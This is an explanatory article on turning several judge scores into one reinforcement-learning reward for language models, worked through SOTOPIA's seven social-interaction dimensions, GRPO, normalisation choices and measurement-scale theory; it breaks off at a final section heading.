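# Combining several evaluation scores into one reward: min-max normalisation, equal weights and their pitfalls

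## The task: turning several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it on language models after the first long stage of training on text, to get models that follow instructions, reason through problems or hold a decent conversation. The score is called the reward, and for a language model it is normally one number per response.

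People usually want more than one thing from a response. A customer-service assistant should fix the customer's problem without being rude or revealing someone else's address. A developer who cares about all of these will score each one separately, often on different scales, and must then combine the scores into the single number used for training. The most common method is to rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 (min-max normalisation) and then take the plain average.

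A dimension is an aspect that gets its own score. A judge is the model, program or person that gives the score. The scalar reward is the single number made by combining the scores.

### Why training needs a single number

The reason lies in the arithmetic of the update. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive one general formula that covers most ways of training a language model. For each token of a response (a word or a piece of one), the training program works out which way to shift the model's parameters to make that token more likely. It then multiplies that shift by a coefficient. In the first stage of training the coefficient is always 1, so every token in the training text gets the same push, good or bad. In REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, the coefficient is the reward itself:

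$$\text{update} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_k \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the response, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses. The reward $r$ is a multiplier, so training raises the probability of a response more when its reward is larger, and lowers it when the reward is negative.

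If seven scores replace the single reward $r$, the formula gives seven updates, which may well conflict, but the parameters can change in only one way. Because the formula is linear in $r$, adding the seven updates gives the same result as using the sum of the seven scores as the reward, so adding them implicitly chooses a way to combine the scores. Some methods keep the scores separate for longer, but they must also produce a single change to the parameters.

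### Where the scores come from, and why their ranges differ

When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can score it. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the code against tests. The score is usually 1 or 0. Simple programs can also check whether a response has the required format and how long it is. The length score might fall with every word over a limit, with no obvious minimum.

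For qualities that no program can check, developers often train a reward model on human comparisons. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to score responses so that the probability that people prefer response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, as Wang and colleagues describe. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no upper or lower limit.

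The remaining common option is to give a language model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and ask it for a score on each. The people who write the instructions set the range for each score, and they tend to choose one that suits what they are measuring. SOTOPIA is a good example.

### The running example: seven scores for a conversation

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations, to measure how well language models handle other people. Two agents play characters with personalities, occupations and secrets, and each has a private goal. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer is told to get it for $80 and the seller to get $90. On each turn, an agent can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave, and a conversation lasts at most 20 turns. SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios and 40 characters.

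At the end, a judge gives each agent a whole-number score on each of seven dimensions, and higher is always better. The instructions to human raters explain what many of the scores mean.

| Dimension | Range | What zero means | Other marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Little or no progress towards the agent's goal | 10: complete success |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Behaviour neither natural nor in character | 10: fully believable |
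| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | The agent learned nothing new | 10: much new and important information |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | No significant change | 5: from strangers to best friends; −5: they will never talk again |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | No gain or loss | 1: a free pizza |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | No secret came out | −10: critical secrets leaked |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | No rule broken | Slightly below 0: impoliteness; −10: a serious crime |

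So zero is the worst possible mark on three dimensions, the midpoint on two and the best possible mark on the other two. Relationships and bank balances can get worse as well as better, which is why their scales extend above and below zero. Zhou and colleagues write that keeping secrets and obeying rules "should be considered as a baseline for the agents", so an agent loses points for committing a crime but earns none for not committing one.

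The judge in the original work was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It received the same instructions as the human raters and had to write out its reasoning before giving a mark. Its agreement with people varied considerably by dimension. On conversations played by models, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.71 for goal, 0.62 for financial benefit and 0.56 for relationship, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secret. On those last two, GPT-4 also tended to be more generous than people were. Low correlations are partly expected where nearly everyone gets close to full marks (GPT-4's own average as a player was −0.14 on secret). Still, the seven scores that go into the reward are not equally reliable, and the plain average doesn't account for this.

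Zhou and colleagues formally define the simulation's reward as a vector with one entry per dimension. According to the project's website, Sotopia, a single score "falls short in capturing the richness of these interactions". They do average the seven scores to compare pairs of models at a glance. This is convenient for evaluation because readers can still check the separate scores, but a training algorithm that receives only the average has no access to them.

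### The recipe in full

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, use the recipe on exactly these seven dimensions. Their reward for an agent, in simplified notation, is

$$r = \frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{s_1 - a_1}{b_1 - a_1} + \frac{s_2 - a_2}{b_2 - a_2} + \dots + \frac{s_7 - a_7}{b_7 - a_7}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the agent's raw score on the first dimension, $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the lowest and highest scores that its scale allows (the declared range), and so on up to the seventh. Each fraction turns the worst possible score into 0 and the best possible into 1, and the average of seven such fractions also lies between 0 and 1.

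Li and colleagues use the reward to choose instructions for a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Before each turn, a selection algorithm picks one of twelve written strategies, such as opening with a small concession or hinting at a better offer elsewhere, and adds it to the character's description. A second language model scores the conversation after every turn, the formula combines the scores into a reward, and a small neural network learns from these rewards to predict which strategy will work best at a given point. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) takes the more usual approach of training the language model itself by reinforcement learning, also with a reward built from several dimensions.

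An invented episode illustrates the arithmetic. The seller of the antique chair wants $90 and gets $88, which is close (goal 8) and leaves him slightly better off (financial 1). He stays in character throughout (believability 9), learns a few useful facts about the buyer (knowledge 4) and parts on good terms (relationship 2). He breaks no rules. But he lets slip that he needs the cash by Friday, which he had meant to keep secret, and the judge gives him −3 for it.

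| Dimension | Raw score | Calculation | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 8 | (8 − 0) / 10 | 0.8 |
| Believability | 9 | (9 − 0) / 10 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge | 4 | (4 − 0) / 10 | 0.4 |
| Relationship | 2 | (2 + 5) / 10 | 0.7 |
| Financial | 1 | (1 + 5) / 10 | 0.6 |
| Secret | −3 | (−3 + 10) / 10 | 0.7 |
| Social rules | 0 | (0 + 10) / 10 | 1.0 |
| Total | 21 | | 5.1 |

The reward is 5.1 / 7, or about 0.729. Apart from the slip, the marks are ordinary. In the original experiments, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 on goal, 9.28 on believability, 3.73 on knowledge, 1.94 on relationship and 0.81 on financial benefit.

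Something in the table is easy to miss. All seven scales are ten points wide, so the rescaling divides every score by ten and then adds a constant: 0.5 for relationship and for financial benefit, 1 for secret and for social rules, nothing for the rest. The constants add up to 3. The whole formula therefore reduces to

$$r = \frac{\text{mean of the seven raw scores}}{10} + \frac{3}{7}$$

and the episode confirms it, since the raw mean is 3 and 0.3 + 0.429 = 0.729. On SOTOPIA, then, normalisation never changes which of two episodes comes out ahead. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, report the plain mean of the raw scores, with no rescaling at all, and would rank any set of episodes in the same order. This is a lucky feature of the design. Had the judge marked goal from 0 to 100 and left the other scales alone, the raw mean would have been mostly a measure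 of goal, and the rescaling would have mattered a great deal.

The added 3/7 affects what a given reward means. An agent that scores zero on all seven dimensions, having achieved nothing and convinced nobody but also leaked nothing and broken no rules, gets a reward of 0.43. A reward of exactly 0 requires the worst possible mark on every dimension, including leaking critical secrets and committing a serious crime. Puzzlingly, Li and colleagues describe a polite but deadlocked argument between a homeowner and a houseguest as earning a reward of 0. Full marks for secrets and rules alone would give it at least 2/7, or 0.29, under their formula, so the 0 presumably comes from some other calculation.

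Percentage gains can also mislead, because they depend on where zero falls on the scale. On the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, Li and colleagues report that their method raised relationship from 1.32 to 2.43, a gain of 84%, and knowledge from 4.37 to 5.47, a gain of 25%. Both scores rose by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The relationship gain looks three times as large only because zero is in the middle of that scale, which makes the starting score a small number. After rescaling, relationship goes from 0.632 to 0.743, a gain of 18%.

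### From reward to training: GRPO

A reward of 0.729 says little by itself. Whether training should encourage the response depends on what else the model might have done. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the *DeepSeekMath* paper, gets its standard of comparison from the model's own attempts. Some earlier methods trained a second network, the value model, to predict how well a response ought to score. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt instead, scores them all, and computes for each response the advantage, given by *SVoT* (2026) as

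$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0.73, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50. The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation about 0.083, so the advantages are roughly 1.32, 0.36, −0.24 and −1.44. The advantage replaces the reward in the REINFORCE formula, with the same value for every token of a response. Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. The third becomes less likely because it scored below the group's average, even though it was not a bad response. Other terms in the method limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point.

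Subtracting the mean removes any constant that all the rewards share, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common factor, so the 3/7 and the division by ten in the SOTOPIA reward cancel out. A GRPO run on these seven scores would compute almost the same advantages from the mean of the raw scores as from the normalised reward. The only difference would come from the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

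### Three decisions inside the formula

Anyone who uses this seemingly routine recipe has chosen the end points of each scale, the weights, and a sum as the way to combine the scores.

The end points determine which scores become 0 and 1. Papers disagree on them even for SOTOPIA. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) lists the financial scale as 0 to 10, which would turn the seller's financial score of 1 into 0.1, whereas Li and colleagues' range gives 0.6.

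Each of the seven dimensions has a weight of 1/7. Equal weighting is itself a choice. Because every scale is ten points wide, it makes one raw point on any dimension worth 1/70 of the reward, whether the point is for learning a new fact or for not breaking the law.

The sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. A second seller might get everything he asked for (goal 10), with believability 9, knowledge 6, relationship 3, financial benefit 3 and no rules broken, but give away his most damaging secret and score −10 for it. His raw scores would also add up to 21, giving the same reward of 0.729. In the same GRPO group, the two sellers' conversations would receive identical advantages.

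## Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1

The instructions for SOTOPIA's judge set a lowest and a highest mark for every dimension, so the end points in the formula can be taken from them. For most rewards, the end points are harder to set. A reward might combine a word count, the result of a test program, a grade from 1 to 5 and the unbounded output of a reward model. Before averaging these scores, a developer has to decide what counts as 0 and 1 on each, and those decisions can change which response gets the highest reward.

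### The procedure, step by step

Higher must mean better on every dimension, and some raw scores run the other way. Ojeda, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *My Chemical Harness*, search by computer for molecules that bind to a particular enzyme and that a laboratory could actually make. One of their scores, synthetic accessibility, estimates how hard a molecule is to make, so a low score is good news. They convert it to a score between 0 and 1 for the search to maximise. The simplest conversion of this kind swaps the ends of the min-max formula:

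$$\text{higher is better: } \frac{s-a}{b-a} \qquad\qquad \text{lower is better: } \frac{b-s}{b-a}$$

As before, $s$ is the raw score, and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the scale. Synthetic accessibility conventionally runs from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard), so a raw score of 2 would become (10 − 2) / 9, or 0.89.

A score's name doesn't reliably show whether higher is better. A tutorial from ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for open AI models, builds a reward for a customer-support chatbot from three graders called harmfulness, relevance and correctness, each of which returns a grade from 1 to 5. A response with grades of 5, 4 and 3, in that order, earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.1. A higher harmfulness grade raises the reward, so 5 has to mean harmless. If a developer swapped in a grader that used 5 to mean harmful, the program would reward the chatbot for harmful responses without raising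 an error.

Some quantities, such as the length of a summary, are best somewhere in the middle, and neither formula suits them. A developer can instead score the distance from a target, or set limits and reject whatever falls outside them. Ojeda and colleagues allow such limits on any molecular property. They also treat a molecule whose recipe fails as invalid instead of giving it a low score, which keeps failures from becoming the minimum when scores are rescaled by the data.

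The developer next chooses the end points. If the judge has written instructions, the lowest and highest scores they allow are the obvious choice. For a quantity without limits, the developer has to pick two values beyond which further differences don't matter, then clip the rescaled score, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

One formula in Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, does all of this at once. They trained models on SOTOPIA-style conversations and noticed that the answers were getting longer without getting any better. Their length score for an answer of $L$ tokens is

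$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \text{clip}\left(-\frac{L-250}{75},\,-1,\,1\right)\right]$$

where the clip function holds its first argument between −1 and 1. An answer of 175 tokens or fewer scores 1, one of 250 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 325 or more scores 0. This is the lower-is-better formula with end points 175 and 325. (Wang and colleagues call 250 the target length and describe a penalty for deviating from it, but under the formula a shorter answer never scores worse.) Outside the end points the score is flat. An answer of 400 tokens and one of 2,000 both get 0, so this score gives training no reason to prefer the shorter one.

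Changing the end points had little effect on the trained model's performance. When Wang and colleagues moved the target to 200 tokens, which shifted the end points to 125 and 275, average output fell from 647 tokens to 566. The average goal score went from 8.95 to 8.93 on all scenarios and from 7.85 to 8.00 on the hard ones.

If the end points come from the data and every response has the same score, the maximum equals the minimum and the formula divides zero by zero. Most numerical software then returns "not a number", which spreads through the average and ruins the whole update. Programmers usually prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which turns every score into 0, or by assigning a fixed value such as 0.5. The choice of value doesn't affect comparisons within a group of responses, because they all get the same one, but it does affect comparisons between groups. For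 example, if every response to a prompt keeps its secrets perfectly and the program gives them all 0 for secrecy, an algorithm that compares rewards across prompts will use the same secrecy score for them as for the worst leak.

### Origin and width

Min-max normalisation subtracts something (the origin, $a$) and then divides by something (the width, $b - a$). These do very different things to the combined reward. Write $w_j$ for the weight of dimension $j$, $s_j$ for the raw score, $a_j$ for the origin and $W_j$ for the width. Then

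$$r = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{s_j - a_j}{W_j} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{W_j}\,s_j \;-\; \sum_j \frac{w_j\,a_j}{W_j}$$

The last sum contains no scores, so it is the same for every response. A mistake in an origin moves all the rewards up or down together and leaves their order alone. The widths stay attached to the scores. They set the exchange rate, which is the number of points on one dimension that make up for one point lost on another. To make up for a lost point on dimension $k$, a response needs

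$$\frac{w_k / W_k}{w_j / W_j}$$

extra points on dimension $j$. With equal weights this is just $W_j / W_k$. With SOTOPIA's equal widths, every exchange rate is one to one, which is why the normalised average and the raw average rank episodes identically.

By the same algebra, the disagreement over SOTOPIA's financial scale only shifts every reward by a constant. Wang and colleagues also list this scale as 0 to 10, whereas Li and colleagues list it as −5 to 5. Both ranges are ten points wide, so using 0 to 10 instead of −5 to 5 lowers every reward by 0.5 / 7, or about 0.07. For example, the reward for an episode that scores zero on everything drops from 3/7 to 2.5/7. If one of these papers had listed the scale as 0 to 5, each financial point would have counted double.

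If the assumed minimum is too high, though, clipping erases the differences between scores below it. A sample annotation in *Sotopia-RL* gives −1 for finances to a character who offers to buy a friend a bubble tea. On a scale from 0 to 10 that becomes −0.1, and clipping turns it into 0, the same score as for someone who neither gained nor lost anything. A character who signed away his house would also get 0, so the financial score would not penalise losses of any size during training.

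Ignoring a scale's minimum can also make the rescaled range too narrow. People often rescale a grade from 1 to 5 by dividing it by 5, which gives values from 0.2 to 1. These fall between 0 and 1 but span only 0.8. If the developer then gives the grade the same weight as a 0-to-10 score divided by 10, it has four fifths of the intended influence. Subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4 gives the full range from 0 to 1.

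ModelScope's tutorial skips the rescaling and averages the raw grades. This works because all three graders use the same scale. The reward can range from 1 to 5, and the example's 4.1 corresponds to 0.775 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer added a fourth check that returns 0 or 1, with the same weight, it could change the reward only a quarter as much as a grader could.

### Declared and observed ranges

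Li and colleagues take their end points from the declared range. *Sotopia-RL* uses the observed range, the lowest and highest scores that occur in the data. It assigns rewards to single utterances and takes each dimension's minimum and maximum from "the range of scores for that dimension across the dataset". The dataset contains conversations generated by GPT models talking to themselves. The scores are rescaled before reinforcement learning, and a reward model then learns to predict the resulting rewards.

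A program can also take the minimum and maximum over a batch (all the responses in one training update) or over the group of responses to a single prompt. Once frozen, a dataset range works like a declared range whose end points come from data. A batch range changes with every update, and a group range changes with every prompt.

Observed ranges work for scores with no stated limits, and they make each dimension fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, even if the judge never scores below 6. The drawback is that the widths of the ranges, and so the exchange rates between dimensions, depend on which responses happen to be in the data. Suppose the goal scores in a dataset run from 0 to 10 but the relationship scores only from −1 to 4. The widths are 10 and 5, so with equal weights a relationship point is worth two goal points, although nobody chose that ratio. One more conversation with a relationship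 score of −5 would have widened the relationship range to 9, making a relationship point worth only about 1.1 goal points.

### How a third response can reverse a ranking

When the minimum and maximum come from the group or batch, adding one response can reverse the order of two others. For example, suppose three responses to the same prompt are scored on two dimensions, each with a declared range of 0 to 10.

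| Response | Raw scores | Rescaled by observed range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 8 | 0.33, 1 | 0.67 |
| Q | 8, 7 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 5, 6 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Q has a higher combined score than P. The observed scores span 3 points on the first dimension (5 to 8) and 2 points on the second (6 to 8). Q's two-point lead on the first is therefore worth 2/3, which is more than P's one-point lead on the second, worth 1/2.

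Now the model happens to produce a fourth response, S, which fails completely on the first dimension.

| Response | Raw scores | Rescaled by observed range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 8 | 0.75, 1 | 0.875 |
| Q | 8, 7 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 5, 6 | 0.625, 0 | 0.31 |
| S | 0, 7 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |

P now beats Q, although neither one's raw scores have changed. Adding S widened the first dimension's range from 3 to 8, so Q's two-point lead there shrank from 2/3 to 1/4 after normalisation. The second dimension's range stayed at 2, so P's lead there did not change. With the declared range, P scores 0.7 and Q scores 0.75 whether or not S is included.

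Decision analysts call this rank reversal, and they usually discuss it for lists of options chosen deliberately, such as sites for a factory. In training, the list is a random sample. With group ranges, which of two unchanged responses training favours can therefore depend on whether S happens to be in the group. A frozen dataset range avoids this within a run because every response is scaled with the same end points. But the exchange rate between the scores is still arbitrary, and it depends on the most extreme scores in the dataset throughout the run.

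### Outliers, noise and moving ranges

Outliers distort rescaled scores most when the original scale has no limits. Suppose four responses to a prompt are 210, 250, 300 and 5,000 words long, and shorter is better. Rescaled by the observed range, they score 1, 0.992, 0.981 and 0. The longest response makes the other three scores almost equal, although a reader would care about the difference between 210 words and 300. If the developer instead sets the end points at 200 and 400 words and clips anything outside them, the scores are 0.95, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. If there are no obvious end points, a developer can use the 5th and 95th percentiles of a large sample instead of the minimum and maximum, so that a few extreme scores don't set the scale.

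The opposite problem arises when the responses barely differ. If four responses score 8, 8, 8 and 9 for goal, rescaling by the group range turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1, as it would for 0, 0, 0 and 10. A language-model judge can easily be one point off, and the rescaling turns that one point into the largest possible difference. Setting a minimum width for the range helps. If the program never divides by less than 4, for example, the scores become 0, 0, 0 and 0.25.

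Using each batch's range causes another problem because the model improves during training. Knowledge scores might run from 2 to 6 early on and from 5 to 7 later. A raw score of 5 would then become 0.75 at the start and 0 at the end, and each extra knowledge point would add 0.5 instead of 0.25. The average rescaled score also no longer shows progress, because the lowest score in each batch becomes 0.

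A moving range causes more trouble when training reuses old rewards. Li and colleagues store the reward from every turn in a buffer and keep training their small predictive network on samples from it. Because they use the declared range, a reward from turn 2 and one from turn 18 are in the same units. They also report that the average reward of a single fixed strategy drifts during a conversation, with a variance between 0.004 and 0.015 depending on the strategy, which they attribute to the two speakers adapting to each other. If the end points had also been moving, nobody could have separated the effect of that movement from the effect of the speakers adapting.

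### Judges that use only part of the scale

The declared range also has a weakness, because judges seldom use all of it. Wang and colleagues had three language models judge the goal scores of two models, one trained with GRPO and one with their own method.

| Judge | GRPO model, all scenarios | GRPO model, hard scenarios | Their model, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 | 7.44 | 7.85 |
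| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 8.55 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.97 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

All three judges agree on the order, but the GRPO model's score drops by 1.43 points from all scenarios to the hard ones when GPT-4o is the judge, and by only 0.53 when Llama is. Wang and colleagues' own model leads on the hard scenarios by 0.41 points with GPT-4o and 0.14 with Llama. They describe Llama as the more generous and less discriminating judge. Dividing the scores by ten does not correct for this. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama for the goal dimension alone would cut both the differences on that dimension and its influence on the combined reward to about a third, without changing the formula.

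The dimensions also differ in how much their scores vary under a single judge. *Sotopia-RL* compares ten training set-ups on the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The average goal score ranges from 5.61 to 7.81 across them, but the average believability score only from 8.81 to 9.01. The combined score can also vary little. Li and colleagues compare their written strategies over 450 scenarios, and the raw average of the seven scores is 3.79 with no strategy and 4.00 with the best ones, or 0.81 and 0.83 after rescaling. These are averages over many conversations, which vary less than single conversations do, so the range for any one prompt is wider than these figures suggest. Still, a reward that can in theory go from 0 to 1 may stay within a small part of that interval.

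If scores on every dimension fell within an equally narrow range, it wouldn't matter much, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation anyway. But if one dimension has a narrower range than another, it has less influence on the combined reward. When a judge squeezes real differences into two points out of ten, it is reasonable to go back to normalising by the observed range, provided that the developer measures that range once on a varied sample and then freezes it.

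But scores can also bunch together because the responses really are alike. For example, nearly all SOTOPIA secrecy scores are at or close to 0, and GPT-4's scores agreed poorly with human scores. Stretching the few non-zero scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 would mostly amplify the judge's mistakes. One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the judge some deliberately terrible responses. If those also get a 7, the judge is causing the bunching.

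### Other ways to rescale

Alternatives to min-max normalisation differ mainly in what they use as the reference point and the unit. The table applies each rule to P and Q, first in a group with R and then after S joins. Each entry is the average over the two dimensions.

| Rescaling | Formula for a score $s$ | P and Q, with R | P and Q, with R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared range | $(s-a)/(b-a)$ | 0.70, **0.75** | 0.70, **0.75** |
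| Observed range | $(s-\min)/(\max-\min)$ | 0.67, **0.75** | **0.875**, 0.75 |
| z-score | $(s-\text{mean})/\text{std}$ | 0.48, **0.67** | **0.92**, 0.55 |
| Rank | share of the other responses beaten | 0.75, 0.75 | **0.83**, 0.75 |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma((s-c)/\tau)$ | 0.72, **0.77** | 0.72, **0.77** |
| Reference anchoring | $(s-s_{\text{ref}})/W$ | 0.10, **0.15** | 0.10, **0.15** |

The sigmoid uses centre $c = 5$ and scale $\tau = 2$. Reference anchoring uses a reference response that scores 7 and 5, and a width of $W = 10$. In the rank row, a tie counts as half a win. Only the rules that take their numbers from the group are sensitive to S.

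A **z-score** is a score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO uses the z-score of the combined reward as the advantage. *GDPO* computes z-scores for each dimension separately within a group before adding them, which is called decoupled normalisation. A z-score needs no end points, and it is the same whether the judge marks from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. However, it doesn't stay between 0 and 1, and it discards the group's overall level, so a group of excellent responses can get the same z-scores as a group of dreadful ones. It also stretches small differences. Scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 give −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and so do scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10.

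Outliers also remain a problem, especially in small groups. Wang and colleagues give a reward of −2 to any answer in the wrong format, while correctly formatted answers get between 0 and 1. Suppose three valid answers in a group earn 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the group also contains one badly formatted answer with −2, their z-scores become 0.48, 0.58 and 0.67. Training then encourages even the worst valid answer and hardly distinguishes it from the best. That may be acceptable early on, when the model still has to learn the format.

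**Ranks.** Replacing each score with the share of other responses it beats removes outliers but loses the size of every difference. Responses of 210, 250, 300 and 5,000 words get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and would get the same if the last were 301 words long. As the table shows, an extra response can still change the outcome, because it affects how many others each response beats.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, get ranks without any scores to begin with. They train a model to write fiction, and a frozen copy of the original model compares the responses in each group two at a time, separately for every criterion in a rubric. A response's reward on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

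$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ and 0 otherwise. A judge cannot cramp its scale here, since it has none. The method is expensive, though. A group of 16 responses needs 120 comparisons for each criterion. And as long as every comparison has one winner, the group's average is always exactly 0.5, so the reward curve is no use for tracking progress.

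Motwani and colleagues therefore measure progress by comparing the trained model with the original. On a fiction-writing benchmark, their model won 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on absolute rubric scores won 57.5%. Their method also introduces the criteria one at a time during training, so measuring progress this way explains only part of the difference, and the results don't show how much.

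The sigmoid $\sigma$ always returns a value between 0 and 1, so it suits reward models with unbounded scores and never needs clipping. With a fixed centre and scale, it preserves the order of scores on a single dimension. However, the amount a one-point gain adds to the result depends on the starting score. With a centre of 0 and a scale of 1, going from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 8 raises it by less than 0.02. A developer may want this, since it removes most of the gain from pushing an already high score higher. Unlike the origin in min-max normalisation, the centre affects the ranking by combined reward, because a one-point gain adds most near the centre.

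A reward model trained on human comparisons already uses $\sigma$ to turn a difference in scores into a probability, so a natural centre is the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt. With that centre and a scale of 1, the rescaled score is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference.

**Reference anchoring** replaces the origin in the plain formula with the reference model's score, so that 0 means "as good as the reference model". This makes scores comparable between easy and hard prompts. For example, a goal score of 6 is an improvement if the model scored 3 on that prompt before training, but a decline if it scored 8. Within one prompt, anchoring has no effect if the width stays fixed, because it subtracts the same number from every response and GRPO cancels this when it subtracts the mean.

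Anchoring has more effect when the anchor also sets the width. Wang and colleagues do this for goal scores, and their reference is the conversation itself just before the model's reply. If the goal score was $s_0$ before the reply and $s_1$ after it, the reward is

$$\frac{\hat g + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} (s_1 - s_0)/(10 - s_0) & \text{if } s_1 \ge s_0 \\ (s_1 - s_0)/s_0 & \text{if } s_1 < s_0 \end{cases}$$

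A reply that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5. A gain is measured as a share of the points still available, and a loss as a share of the points that could be lost. Going from 2 to 3 earns 0.56 and going from 9 to 10 earns 1, so the second gain adds eight times as much to the 0.5 baseline as the first. Wang and colleagues want a usable training signal at every stage of a conversation, including the end, when only small gains remain. If the score is already 10 and stays there, the formula gives 0/0, so an implementation needs a special rule for the best possible outcome. If this reward were averaged with other dimensions, a one-point change in the goal score would also count for a different amount from turn to turn, depending on the score before the reply.

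They also trained a version that used only the absolute goal score. On the hard scenarios, its average goal score was 7.21, compared with 7.85 for the anchored version, and its average over all seven dimensions was 2.91, compared with 3.54. Its output was also longer, at 726 tokens compared with 647. The two versions differ in both the anchor and the width, so either could explain the anchored version's better results. The changing width is the more likely explanation, because anchoring alone would cancel out in GRPO's group comparison.

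## What a common scale assumes about comparing dimensions

Two scores that both lie between 0 and 1 are not necessarily in the same unit. The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) gives the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both scales have a stretch from 0 to 100, but a Celsius degree is nine fifths the size of a Fahrenheit degree, so adding 10 degrees of one to 10 degrees of the other gives a meaningless total unless the units are converted first. Temperature scales have a known conversion, but politeness and accuracy do not, and rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 does not create one. A developer who averages the rescaled scores is still choosing a conversion between them.

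### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Which calculations make sense for a score depends on what its numbers mean. An ordinal scale, such as poor, fair, good and excellent, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as word count or price, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

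Averaging requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a judge gives each response one of those four labels for accuracy and another for tone. Response A has excellent accuracy and poor tone, and response B is good on both. The developer has to turn the labels into numbers before rescaling and averaging.

| Numbers for poor, fair, good, excellent | A's average after rescaling | B's average after rescaling |
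|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = **0.67** |
| 0, 1, 2, 5 | (1 + 0) / 2 = **0.50** | (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.40 |

Both numberings put the labels in the right order, and the judge's labels are the same under each. The winner depends only on the numerical gap between "excellent" and "good", which the judge's labels don't specify.

A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 may still have this problem, because it may be using the numbers only as labels. The range explanations for human raters in *SOTOPIA-$\pi$* (2024) describe only the two ends of the secrecy scale, so whether −5 is half as bad as −10 depends on the rater's habits. The government manual calls for people who assign such scores to check that a difference of 20 points always reflects half the improvement of a difference of 40, and suggests giving them worked examples with scores attached. SOTOPIA's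 free pizza, worth 1 point of financial benefit, is one such example, but a rater would need several more to know what scores of 2, 3 and 4 mean.

Averaging dimensions requires more than a perfect interval scale on each one. Economists met the same problem when they tried to add up different people's welfare. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule can build a social ranking from individual rankings alone. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that putting each person's welfare on an interval scale doesn't help if welfare can't be compared between people. The kind of comparison needed depends on the rule. With dimensions in place of people, the requirements are:

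| Rule for ranking responses | Needed within each dimension | Needed between dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one dimension, worse on none | Order | Nothing, but most pairs stay unranked |
| Lowest score | Order | Equal scores must be equally good |
| Sum or average | Equal steps | A known exchange rate between steps |
| Product | Equal steps and a true zero | Nothing |

Averaging the scores requires an exchange rate between dimensions but, unlike taking the lowest score, it doesn't require their levels to be comparable. After rescaling, 0.5 for relationship means that nothing changed between the two people, while 0.5 for secrecy means a raw score of −5. A rule based on the lowest score would treat these as equally bad. Averaging doesn't depend on that comparison, because moving a whole scale up or down only adds the same constant to every reward.

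### The price of a leaked secret

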